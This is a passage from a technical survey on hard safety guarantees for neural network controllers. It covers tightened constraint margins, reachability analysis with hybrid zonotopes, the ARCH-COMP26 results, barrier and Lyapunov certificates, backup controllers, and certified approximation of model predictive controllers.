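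In the second test, a learned ReLU network classified which actions were safe in each state. Such a network is piecewise affine, so the actions it accepts form a union of polyhedra, which numbered between 5,325 and 13,251 in this test. Chung and Kousik ran 3,000 trajectories of ten steps for each of three such networks. No trajectory broke a constraint with the two networks they had verified. With the third, unverified network, about 20 trajectories violated the safety limits, and about five reached a state where the layer found no permitted action. The projection worked correctly in all three cases, but the unverified network had accepted unsafe actions.

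Chung and Kousik concede that solving an optimization at every input limits ShardNet's speed.

### Turning a tolerance into a hard limit

Tightening the limits can compensate for any small violation that remains after the search, just as it compensates for the network's error in preventive learning. The layer works with g(x, u) ≤ −τ, where τ is at least the largest violation that can remain anywhere in D and at most the largest margin that the constraints allow.

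The bound on the remaining violation has to cover every input and every raw output. In the running example with c = 1, the raw output is clipped to ±0.5 and only the next-state limit is tightened, to |x⁺| ≤ 0.99. At x = 1 the tightened limit requires u ≤ −0.21, and the worst raw output, 0.5, exceeds this by 0.71. No other state in D has a larger initial excess. HardNet++ with ε = 1 multiplies the excess by 2/3 at each step, so after 11 steps at most 0.0082 remains, which is less than the margin of 0.01, and the largest next state is 0.9982. The original limit, |x⁺| ≤ 1, therefore holds for every x in D and all network weights. Without the tightening, the next state could still be as large as 1.0081 after 11 steps.

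For FSNet, the theorem implies that after N steps no limit is exceeded by more than √((1 − μ/L)ᴺφ(z)). An engineer who knows μ, L and the largest possible φ(z) over D can use this bound to choose N. For Πnet, Grontas and colleagues measure how quickly the violation falls on 100 test problems. Their results suggest a sensible margin but do not prove that it is large enough.

When the constants are unknown, the software can check the real limits after each step and stop as soon as they hold. Tightening the limits used in the search still matters, because otherwise a search that approaches the boundary from outside may never pass the check. If the tightened search converges, its limit point is strictly inside the real limits, so it must pass after finitely many steps. The number of steps isn't known in advance, so a controller with a deadline also needs a fallback action. If a strictly feasible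 action p(x) is available, the scaling formula from the previous section can pull the last output back to the boundary, at least for convex inequalities.

Chung and Kousik suggest a similar margin for a different error. When a learned network defines the safe set, they advise projecting onto the actions where the network's output is at most −ε instead of 0, because the network is most likely to be wrong near the boundary. They don't bound its errors, so the margin makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

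Tightening cannot help with equalities, because an equality has no margin to tighten. Linear equalities are easy to satisfy by substitution or by a final projection onto A, as in Πnet. For non-linear equalities, the layer must solve for some of the outputs, as DC3 does, or the engineer must accept an error and account for its consequences. When the constraints leave no margin, as in the running example with c = 2.5, only an exact method such as a clamp can satisfy the limits.

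## Keeping the state inside the region over time

An enforcement layer guarantees that the current action is allowed, provided that an allowed action exists. The current action also determines whether one will exist at the next step. Suppose the limit in the running example is |x| ≤ 3 and the state is 2.6. The strongest push, u = −0.5, leads to 2.62, which is allowed. But because the state is already above 2.5, it keeps growing whatever the controller does. Even with the strongest push at every step, the state reaches 2.93 after eight allowed steps. The same push then leads to 3.02, so the controller has no allowed action left.

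In *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wei and Liu (2021) call the missing property persistent feasibility. Their example is a car still far from the vehicle in front but approaching too fast to brake in time. The remedy is to replace the stated limit with a stricter one that keeps the state in a control invariant set, which here means |x| ≤ 2.5.

Wei and Liu also show how a finite number of tests can prove that every state in a candidate set has an allowed action. Each test needs a margin to cover the states between tests. In the running example, two states that are δ apart lead to next states 1.2δ apart under the same action. If every state lies within δ of a test state, and each test state has an action that leads into the set with 1.2δ to spare, then every state has an allowed action. For |x| ≤ 2, the strongest push from the edge leads to 1.9, which leaves 0.1 to spare.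 With δ = 0.08, 26 evenly spaced test states, including both edges, are enough for the proof. At c = 2.5 there is nothing to spare at the edge, so no spacing is small enough.

### Room for disturbances

Real systems also respond to forces that the controller neither chooses nor foresees. Add a disturbance w to the running example, with |w| ≤ 0.1:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w.

The controller has to keep |x⁺| ≤ c for every possible w, so it needs |1.2x + u| ≤ c − 0.1. At x = c this requires u ≤ −0.2c − 0.1. Since the actuator can't go below −0.5, this is possible only if c ≤ 2. A disturbance with a fifth of the actuator's strength therefore shrinks the largest region by a fifth. If the state starts above 2, a steady disturbance of 0.1 moves it further from 2 at every step, even with u = −0.5, because x⁺ − 2 = 1.2(x − 2).

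For c = 1, the allowed actions at x = 1 shrink from [−0.5, −0.2] to [−0.5, −0.3]. The rule −0.4x still works, since the next state is at most 0.9, but −0.2x no longer does. The disturbance also limits how small the region can be. Under −0.4x, a steady disturbance of 0.1 holds the state at 0.5. No controller can guarantee a region smaller than |x| ≤ 0.1, because the action is chosen before w is known. If w is unbounded, as with Gaussian noise, staying inside a bounded region can be proved only with some probability, not with certainty.

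### Enclosing all reachable states

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes an enclosure, a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the calculation from that enclosure. If none of the enclosures over N steps contains a forbidden state, no trajectory from the initial set reaches one in those steps.

The difficulty is that errors accumulate. Take the controller −0.4·max(0, x) + 0.4·max(0, −x), initial states from 0.4 to 0.6, and no disturbance. The true next state is 0.8x, so the set shrinks. Interval arithmetic bounds 1.2x and the action separately, as in the single-step check, and adds the two ranges. The width therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 per step:

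| Step | True states | Interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.26 to 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.20 to 0.31 | −0.15 to 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.16 to 0.25 | −0.45 to 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −0.88 to 1.21 |

At step 5 the proof of |x| ≤ 1 fails, although the true states are close to zero. Splitting the initial set into ten pieces only delays the failure until step 10, because each piece starts ten times narrower but its computed bound still grows by a factor of 1.6 per step.

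Zonotopes can prevent this growth by preserving the connection between state and action. A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. The initial states are 0.5 + 0.1ξ, the actions are −0.2 − 0.04ξ, and the next states are 0.4 + 0.08ξ. The result is exact here because the state and action use the same ξ. But when a ReLU switches inside the set, its graph has a kink that a zonotope can only enclose, so the enclosure grows again.

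Hybrid zonotopes avoid this by adding linear equations and variables that equal either −1 or 1, so a single hybrid zonotope can describe a union of polytopes. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) uses them to represent a ReLU network exactly. Each unit adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations.

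They then work backwards from the forbidden states to find every state that leads there in exactly t steps. The controller from the first section has a narrow spike at x = 0.9. If every state above 1 is forbidden, its one-step backward set within D is the interval of width 0.0006 that random tests usually missed. The two-step set consists of two intervals on either side of 0.9, each about 1.5 millionths wide. A system with a linear model is safe for T steps exactly when no initial state lies in any of the backward sets for steps 1 to T, and a MILP can check each set.

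The size of this description grows linearly with the number of steps, but solving the MILP can still take exponential time. A network with 100 units over 20 steps needs at least 2,000 binary variables. The method can include actuator clipping because it adds only two ReLU layers. For a non-linear plant, Zhang and colleagues suggest enclosing the dynamics between piecewise linear bounds, but the result is then no longer exact.

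Forward and backward analysis each cover a fixed number of steps. A forward proof extends to all time if one step's enclosure lies inside an earlier step's, because every later state then stays in the enclosures already computed.

### The 2026 competition for control loops

An annual competition compares reachability tools on neural controllers in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The physical systems evolve in continuous time, and in most of them the controller updates its action at fixed intervals. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far smaller than some networks that verifiers can check in isolation.

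The table gives times for proofs by three of the tools. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
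| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | – | not proved |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 500 | not proved | not proved | – |

These proofs cover much less than a whole operating region. In the attitude benchmark, each of the six state variables starts in an interval 0.01 wide, so covering a range of 1 in every variable would take 10¹² such sets. The quadrotor benchmark has a larger initial set, in which six variables each span 0.8 and the other six are zero. CROWN-Reach split this set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved the property only for a set 100 times narrower in each of the six directions, with a trillionth of the volume.

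Training affects how long a controller takes to verify. In the navigation benchmark, CORA verified the robust controller, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times faster than the standard one.

Verification is harder over many control steps. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times, and CORA could verify it only after reducing the initial range of each variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

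Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its curved speed limit, which depends on the distance to the target. That may only partly explain it, since CORA's enclosures also grew out of control over time. The initial set also comes very close to the speed limit. At its closest corner, the highest speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach found a proof in seven seconds after halving the range of initial velocities.

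Verification sometimes fails because the controller does violate the constraints. Three tools found trajectories that break the limits for the airplane, which has 12 state variables, and for the double pendulum's supposedly more robust controller. The violating pendulum trajectory starts at the corner of the initial set where every variable is at its maximum.

Two other results depend on how the tools model the system. In an aircraft collision benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, but the tools assume a fixed rule for that choice. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. If the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together, both find a collision risk. The proof for the middle choice therefore doesn't cover a pilot who may pick any of the allowed accelerations.

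The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously. It finds a violation for the single pendulum, while the other three tools verify the same controller when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The report's table lists immrax's attitude-control result as a violation, but the text describes it as a successful proof.

### Barrier functions

Reachability analysis follows trajectories, while a barrier function reduces the problem to a condition at each state. The function φ(x) is zero or negative in the region to be kept and positive outside. The controller must choose an action such that

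φ(x⁺) ≤ (1 − γ)φ(x)

for some γ above 0 and at most 1. If φ(x) is at most zero, so is φ(x⁺), which makes the region an invariant set.

For the upper limit in the running example, φ(x) = x − c. With the disturbance at its worst value, the condition becomes

u ≤ γc − (0.2 + γ)x − 0.1.

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary next-state limit. With γ = 0.5, the state may cover at most half the remaining distance to the limit in one step. For c = 1, this lowers the largest allowed action at x = 0.5 from 0.3 to 0.05, but leaves it at −0.3 at the edge, x = 1. A smaller γ makes the controller slow the state down earlier, but it does not enlarge the region, because an allowed action exists at x = c only if c ≤ 2 for either γ.

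In continuous time, suppose the dynamics are affine in the action, ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u. The rate of change of φ is then also affine in u, and requiring it to be at most −κφ(x), for some κ > 0, gives

(∇φ(x)·G(x))u ≤ −κφ(x) − ∇φ(x)·f(x).

This condition defines a half-space of safe actions, so a projection layer can impose it. The obstacle limits in the HardNet and CAffNet vehicle experiments came from conditions of this kind. A digital controller that holds its action between updates enforces the condition only at each update, so the designer also needs a margin for the time in between.

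The difficult part is finding φ. Suppose a vehicle at position p must not pass a wall at 10, and it can brake by at most 2. As with POLICEd RL, the obvious choice, φ = p − 10, fails because the acceleration does not affect its rate of change directly. At p = 5 and v = 5 the vehicle has not reached the wall, but it needs a distance of 6.25 to stop. For v ≥ 0, a better choice adds the stopping distance:

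φ = p + v²/4 − 10.

The rate of change of φ is v(1 + a/2), where a is the acceleration. Full braking (a = −2) makes this rate zero, so every state with φ ≤ 0 has an allowed action.

Wei and Liu automate this choice for systems whose model is itself a neural network. Their φ combines the original limit with its rates of change, and an evolutionary search adjusts the coefficients to reduce the share of sampled states that have no allowed action. If no such state remains and the samples are dense enough, the margin test described above turns this result into a proof. The proof is valid only if the Lipschitz constants it uses are true upper bounds.

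Wei and Liu also require φ to decrease by a fixed amount per step when the state is outside the region, which bounds how long the state takes to return. Since a neural network model is generally not affine in the action, the safe actions may form a non-convex set. Wei and Liu therefore solve a MILP at every step. Each solve took 0.36 seconds for a model with 100 ReLUs and 0.8 seconds for one with 200, which is too slow for many robots.

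### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function keeps the state in a region but does not ensure that it approaches a target. A Lyapunov function V also guarantees that the state approaches the target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. For the rule −0.4x without disturbance, V = x² works, because V(x⁺) = 0.64x². With the disturbance, V is guaranteed to fall only where |x| > 0.5, so the proof shows that the state approaches the interval |x| ≤ 0.5 but not that it reaches zero.

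*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to check a learned Lyapunov function V with the verifier α,β-CROWN, in order to establish a region of attraction, a set from which every trajectory converges to the target. The verifier accepts only boxes as inputs, so the candidate region is the part of a box B where V is at most some level ρ. The check must show that, for every x in B, either V(x) > ρ, or the next state is in B and V is lower there. The next state has to be in B because a system that moves in discrete steps could otherwise jump out of the box to a state where V hasn't been checked.

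Very close to the target, the Lyapunov function V and its rate of change are both nearly zero, so bounds with even a small error include both positive and negative values and cannot establish the sign. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* therefore handles a small ball around the target separately. Outside the ball, it checks V with the solver dReal, which repeatedly splits the domain and applies interval arithmetic. Inside, it uses a second, quadratic Lyapunov function obtained from a linear approximation of the system. The size of the second derivatives determines how far from the target this function is valid.

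The method produced certificates for two systems with three state variables each, the chaotic Lorenz equations and a magnetically levitated iron ball. The controller and V were each a network with one hidden layer of 80 units. For the ball, the domain covers gaps from 5.5 to 8.5 millimetres, around a target of 7 millimetres.

The proof inside the small ball needs an upper bound on the second derivatives, but the method uses the largest value among sampled states, which can be too low. The proof would still hold if the true bound were up to about eight times the estimate in the Lorenz example, but only about 1.5 times in the levitated ball example. The bound must also hold slightly outside the small ball, because a trajectory that enters may briefly leave again. Interval bounds on the second derivatives over a larger ball would solve both problems.

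### Reach-avoid certificates and bound-training

For systems with unbounded random noise, *Training with Hard Constraints* trains certificates that bound the probability of reaching a goal before entering an unsafe region. The certificate is a function V that satisfies four conditions on a bounded set of states:

- V is never negative;
- V is at most 1 on the initial states;
- V is at least β on the unsafe states;
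- elsewhere outside the goal, the expected rate of change of V is negative.

The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, because a non-negative quantity that starts at or below 1 and falls on average has at most a 1/β chance of ever reaching β. A 95% guarantee requires β = 20. The four conditions are hard constraints on V, but individual trajectories can still fail.

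Many methods train V on samples and verify it afterwards, but bound-training includes the verification in the loss. It divides the state space into cells and computes a sound bound for every condition on every cell, differentiable in the network's weights. For a condition g ≤ 0, each cell q adds max(0, ḡ(q)) to the loss, where ḡ(q) is an upper bound on g over that cell. If the total loss is zero, no upper bound is above zero, which proves that every condition holds throughout the state space.

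In the running example with the rule −kx, no disturbance and the limit x⁺ ≤ 1, the number of cells affects which controllers training can find. If D = [−1, 1] is split into two cells, the interval bound on [0, 1] is 1.2 for every k, so the loss never reaches zero. With four cells, the bound on [0.5, 1] is 1.2 − 0.5k, which meets the limit once k ≥ 0.4. With eight cells, k ≥ 0.27 is enough, while the true requirement is k ≥ 0.2. Coarser cells therefore exclude some controllers that meet the limit and push training towards ones that are easy to verify.

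Conversely, if a network satisfies all the conditions strictly and the bounds become exact as cells shrink, the loss provably tends to zero under refinement. As with the approximation theorems, training may still fail to find such a network. To limit the number of cells, the method splits only those with the largest violations and merges neighbours that satisfy the conditions comfortably.

The controller can be trained together with the certificate, because it appears in the condition on the expected rate of change. The next table lists results for a target probability of 95%. The upper rows show results for certifying a system with fixed dynamics, and the lower rows show results for training a controller and certificate together. Geometric Brownian motion is a standard random process whose noise grows with the state.

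| System | State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, given controller | 2 | 9,227 | 7 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | 7,319 | 11 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | 61,228 | 1.2 h |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 342,208 | 32 h |
| Inverted pendulum, joint training | 2 | 3,944 | 5 min |
| Lorenz system, joint training | 3 | 68,502 | 3.9 h |
| Tilt-rotor aircraft, joint training | 3 | 167,411 | 23 h |

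An earlier method that verifies after training was faster than bound-training on the pendulum, taking about two minutes, but it used five times as many cells and ran out of memory with three state variables. Bound-training took 27 times as long with five variables as with four, so six variables would probably take weeks.

The sampling-based alternative handles ten variables in under ten seconds, but the conditions may fail on up to about 0.1% of states. The bound 1 − 1/β is valid only if the conditions hold on those states too. If the violating states lie across the only path to the goal, they could affect every trajectory.

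### When the proof no longer applies

All of these proofs concern a model, and the real system may differ from it. In the running example, suppose the growth factor lies somewhere between 1.15 and 1.25 and |w| ≤ 0.1. The largest region that a controller can keep for every possible factor is then

c = (0.5 − 0.1)/(1.25 − 1) = 1.6.

Treating the model error as an extra disturbance gives the same figure, since an error of 0.05 in the factor changes the next state by at most 0.05c. Robust predictive controllers use a similar allowance throughout their planning horizon.

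When engineers estimate the model from noisy data, they need a bound on the noise to determine which models fit the data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* assumes such a bound and requires V to fall for every model consistent with the data. This condition includes extra terms that grow with the noise bound, so fewer controllers satisfy it when the data are noisier. The method also assumes that the true dynamics are a combination of functions from a known list. If friction is missing from the list, the set of possible models does not contain the real system, so the certificate does not apply to the real system.

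Measurement error has a similar effect, but an enforcement layer can hide it. Suppose c = 1 and the true state is 1, but the sensor reads 0.9. With the disturbance included, the layer computes an upper limit of 1 − 0.1 − 1.2·0.9 = −0.18 for the action. This limit is correct for the measured state, but if the network chooses −0.18, the true next state can reach 1.12. If the sensor error is at most 0.1, tightening the next-state limits by 0.12 corrects this.

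A smooth rule may tolerate sensor errors without a correction. For example, the rule −0.4x keeps |x| ≤ 1 for sensor errors up to 0.25. Without the disturbance and the error, the next state would be at most 0.8 in magnitude, and each adds at most 0.1. But the controller can now receive inputs up to 1.25 in magnitude, so a proof about a network's outputs must cover that wider range, even though the true state stays in D.

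Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, point out that most certificates for learned controllers assume access to the true state. They train an observer, a program that estimates the state from the measurements, together with a certificate that bounds the estimation error. One part of the bound decays exponentially from the initial error, and the other is proportional to the largest disturbance in the inputs and measurements. If the controller tolerates errors of that size, the controller's certificate remains valid.

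Because part of the error decays over time, the guarantee may not apply immediately after start-up. If the controller tolerates an error of 0.25, measurement noise accounts for 0.1 and the decaying part starts at 1, the guarantee applies only once that part has fallen to 0.15. Bae and colleagues use a HardNet layer to enforce the certificate's decrease condition on a learned model, so extending the result to the real system again requires a bound on the model's error.

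### Input checks and backup controllers

Since a guarantee holds only on D, software should check every input before using the network's output. For a box with n inputs, this takes 2n comparisons. The check has to use the region the proof covers, which for a Lyapunov certificate is usually a level set of V. This set can be much smaller than the box used for training, so the software has to evaluate V as well.

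Detecting a departure from D is useful only if another controller can still bring the state back. In the running example, suppose the network's proof covers |x| ≤ 1, and a simple backup controller pushes towards zero with full force whenever the state is outside that region. Even against the worst assumed disturbance, the backup moves a state of 1.5 to 1.4, 1.28, 1.14 and then 0.96. It can recover from any state below 2. The proof guarantees that the network keeps 1.2x + u within 0.9 of zero, so a single gust of 1, ten times the assumed maximum, takes the state no further than 1.9. If the proof had covered all of |x| ≤ 2, the same gust could have pushed the state beyond recovery. It is therefore useful to leave a gap between the region where the network operates and the largest region in which the backup can keep the state.

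The software can also check the proposed action before carrying it out. It predicts the worst next state and accepts the action only if that state lies within the backup's region. In this example, that means |1.2x + u| + 0.1 ≤ 2 with |u| ≤ 0.5. Otherwise it uses the backup. This arrangement requires a correct model and a verified backup, but no proof about the network. However, an unverified network may trigger the backup often, and abrupt switches can make the system perform poorly.

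Comparing predictions with measurements can reveal a wrong model while the state is still inside D, which an input check cannot do. If the measured next state differs from 1.2x + u by more than the assumed disturbance and sensor errors allow, some assumption behind the proof is false. The backup must then rely on weaker assumptions than the network does, because a wrong growth factor affects both. For instance, if the factor is 1.25 and the disturbance is the same, the backup can recover only from states below 1.6.

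Aviation guidance treats the declared region as part of the design. In its 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the learned component should work as intended. EASA also asks for monitoring of the inputs' range and distribution, and for a warning to users when the inputs deviate. For a hard constraint proved over a box, only the range matters, because the proof holds for every input in the box however often it occurs. A guarantee based on samples also depends on the distribution, and can fail when the same inputs start to occur in different proportions.

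## Copying a predictive controller with room for error

A model predictive controller (MPC) plans several steps ahead and rejects any action that would make a later constraint violation unavoidable. A neural network that copies the MPC closely enough can also avoid these violations. The engineer designs the MPC to tolerate any error of up to ε in the action, then proves that the network's action never differs from the MPC's by more than ε.

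### What the predictive controller guarantees

At each time step, the controller measures the state x₀ and solves

minimize ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N)
subject to xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ, uₙ), xₙ in X, uₙ in U, x_N in T.

Here f is the model, ℓ is the cost of a step, V is the cost of the final state and N is the horizon. X and U are the sets of permitted states and actions. The controller applies u₀ and discards the rest of the plan.

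The terminal region T keeps the controller out of states from which it cannot avoid breaking a limit. Inside T, a simple rule called the terminal law respects every limit and keeps the state in T. In the running example, the rule −0.4x respects the actuator limit up to |x| = 1.25 and shrinks the state, so T can be |x| ≤ 1.25. Suppose the state limit is |x| ≤ 3, as in the previous section, where a state of 2.6 was already certain to break it. At full force, an N-step plan reaches T from any state up to 2.5 − 1.25/1.2ᴺ, which is 1.46 for one step, 2.00 for five and 2.30 for ten. No plan of any length reaches T from 2.6, so the controller reports the problem immediately instead of eight steps later.

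If a plan exists now, one also exists at the next step, because the controller can drop the first action, keep the others and append one from the terminal law. By induction, this property, called recursive feasibility, keeps the system within its limits forever. If the terminal law also lowers V at each step by at least that step's cost, the optimal cost falls over time and serves as a Lyapunov function. The argument assumes that the system follows the plan exactly, so it no longer holds when a network chooses slightly different actions.

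### Why engineers replace it

A model predictive control (MPC) solver may be too slow to finish within the controller's time step. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) controlled a simulated chemical reactor with a time step of 0.1 seconds. Each MPC solution took 0.71 seconds on average, while their neural network took 3 milliseconds.

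For a linear model with quadratic costs and linear limits, the MPC law is piecewise affine. In a method called explicit MPC, an engineer computes all the pieces in advance and stores them in a table, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of states and limits. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, tried this method on systems of masses connected by springs. Adding one control input raised the number of pieces from 2,235 to 9,161, and for four of the six systems the calculation had not finished after an hour.

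A network can be much smaller than such a table. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, cite a system with two states where a network cut memory from 518 to 17 kilobytes. They also report a learned controller for a power converter that runs on an inexpensive microcontroller. It acts 10,000 times a second and computes each action in at most 27.5 of the available 100 microseconds.

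In *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, Karg and Lucia (2018) prove that a large enough ReLU network can represent a piecewise affine MPC law exactly. Training rarely finds that network, so the trained copy usually differs from the MPC law.

### Designing the plan to tolerate ε

Let κ(x) be the MPC's action and π(x) the network's. If they differ by at most ε, the next state differs from the planned one by at most L_u·ε, where L_u is a Lipschitz constant that limits how strongly the action affects the next state. The network's error therefore has the same effect as a bounded disturbance. The transfer of the guarantee has four steps:

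1. Choose ε.
2. Design an MPC with tightened limits that tolerates any action error up to ε.
3. Train a network to copy this MPC, and prove that its error is at most ε wherever the MPC has a solution.
4. Conclude that the network keeps the system within the original limits and inside the set of states where the MPC has a solution.

Preventive learning also trains against tightened limits, but its margin only has to cover a single output. Here an error in one action continues to affect the state at later steps. If L limits how much the next state changes per unit change in the current one, a deviation d grows to at most L·d + L_u·ε in one step. Starting from zero, after n steps it is at most

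rₙ = L_u·ε·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

for L ≠ 1. The MPC shrinks the state limits at planned step n by rₙ and the action limits by ε.

These margins are exactly large enough for recursive feasibility. If the network's error moves the next state by L_u·ε and the controller keeps the remaining actions, the state planned for step n moves by up to Lⁿ⁻¹·L_u·ε. That state is now n − 1 steps ahead, so its margin falls from rₙ to rₙ₋₁. This frees Lⁿ⁻¹·L_u·ε, just enough to cover the shift.

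The network's error also moves the end of the plan, so the method needs two terminal regions. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) places a smaller region inside a larger one. The plan must end in the smaller region, and the gap between the two must be large enough to cover the network's error after it has grown over the horizon. The terminal law must bring every state in the larger region into the smaller one in a single step. The larger region must also satisfy the tightened limits for step N − 1, but the paper does not list this condition among its assumptions.

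In the running example L = 1.2 and L_u = 1. With c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the planned actions must satisfy |u| ≤ 0.45, and the margin on the state grows quickly:

| Planned step | Margin without feedback | Margin with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 9.33 | 0.25 |

At step 9 the margin exceeds 1, so no state satisfies the tightened limit. An MPC with a ten-step horizon constrains steps 0 to 9 and therefore has no solution from any state, even though the rule −0.4x keeps the real system safe with an error of 0.05.

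The formula is so pessimistic because it includes no correction of deviations until the plan ends. An engineer can instead assume that each later action includes a correction of −0.4 times the deviation from the plan. The deviation then shrinks by a fifth at each step before the next error is added, so it never exceeds 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25. The correction uses up to 0.1 of the actuator's range, which leaves |u| ≤ 0.35 for a plan of any length.

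The margin must cover real disturbances as well as the network's error in copying the controller. If the system also has the disturbance |w| ≤ 0.1 from the previous section, the margin with feedback approaches 0.75 instead of 0.25. An engineer who expects large disturbances therefore needs a more accurate network.

Hertneck and colleagues use this kind of correction on a non-linear system. They assume a feedback law that brings any two nearby trajectories closer at a known rate, and they check the assumption on a grid of states. In their reactor example, the state limits shrink by 0.22% at the first planned step and by about 27% at the end of a 180-step horizon. They would shrink by at most about 50% however long the horizon. The MPC tolerates an error of 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2. An earlier method that tightens the limits using only Lipschitz constants would have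 tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve.

### Certifying the error on random trajectories

The remaining step is to prove that the network's error is at most ε. Hertneck and colleagues use a statistical test, which works for any kind of network and any MPC law. They draw starting states at random, simulate the system under the network until it reaches the terminal region, and compare the network with the MPC at every step. A trajectory passes if the error never exceeds ε.

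If a share μ̃ of p trajectories passes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit on the true share μ. With confidence 1 − δ,

μ ≥ μ̃ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2p)).

They ran 34,980 trajectories, and 99.87% passed. At 99% confidence, the square root is 0.0087, so μ is at least 99%. They conclude with 99% confidence that the network keeps the system stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states drawn from the same distribution.

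This is much weaker than a hard constraint. About 45 trajectories failed the test, so the network exceeds the error bound at some states. The constraints may still hold there, because meeting the bound is sufficient but not necessary, though the transfer argument no longer proves it.

The true confidence is also lower than the formula gives. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of trajectories chosen in advance, but the procedure keeps adding trajectories until the test passes, which gives a bad network more chances to pass. Here the test passed by a very small margin. The conclusion is probably still correct, because the inequality is loose. For a fixed sample with about 45 failures, an exact binomial calculation would put the failure rate below about 0.2% at the same confidence.

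The whole procedure took roughly 500 hours on a four-core computer, including the computation of 1.6 million MPC solutions for training. Hertneck and colleagues note that parallel computation would shorten it considerably.

### Computing the largest error exactly

If the MPC law is piecewise affine and the network uses ReLUs, a MILP can find the largest error over a polytope of states. The MILP represents the network with the encoding that verifiers use, and the MPC by its optimality conditions, encoded as in preventive learning. The solver then maximizes the difference between π(x) and κ(x).

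Schwan and colleagues applied this to a power converter with two states, current and voltage. The action is the duty cycle, the fraction of time a switch is on. They designed a tube MPC, which plans a path and uses feedback to keep the real state in a tube around it. This controller tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in the duty cycle. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 5,000 samples to copy this controller, and the MILP returned a largest error of 0.073. Because this is below 0.1, the limits on current and voltage hold from every state where the tube MPC has a solution.

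The limits on the action need separate treatment, because an action that is 0.073 above a permitted one may not be permitted. Clipping the network's output to the limits solves this and, as Fabiani and Goulart point out, can't increase the error, because the MPC's action is already within them. The clip must use the real limits. Schwan and colleagues describe clipping to the range from −1 to 1, although their converter's duty cycle has to lie between 0 and 1.

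Fabiani and Goulart calculated exact errors for networks of 40 to 70 hidden units on their spring systems, which have four to eight states. The calculation took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes. The largest errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.283, and each was below the tolerance they had derived for the MPC, which ranged from 0.47 to 1.78. But these tolerances are approximate, because they estimated some of the underlying quantities numerically.

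An error that is small everywhere can still act like a steady disturbance and keep the system away from its target. Schwan and colleagues switch to a linear controller near the target to prevent this. Fabiani and Goulart instead limit how fast the error can change there, which makes it shrink to zero as the state approaches the target, provided it is zero at the target. Four of their six networks met this condition. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses an error bound that varies with the state and derives how wide and deep a network has to be for a closed-loop guarantee, whereas earlier work certified networks only after training.

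Schwan and colleagues also have a test that doesn't need a robust MPC. It directly checks that the original MPC's optimal cost falls at every step when the network controls the system. The test verified a converter network whose largest error was 0.24. On a double integrator, it also verified small networks that failed Fabiani and Goulart's conditions. But the solver has to handle a non-convex quadratic objective, which is generally harder than solving a MILP.

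*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) extends the exact approach to uncertain linear systems whose matrices may vary within a polytope. As in other MILP checks, the main obstacle is computation time. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) tries to reduce this time by calculating tighter bounds on the network's units and carrying them through the linear dynamics.

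### Dense samples and Lipschitz constants

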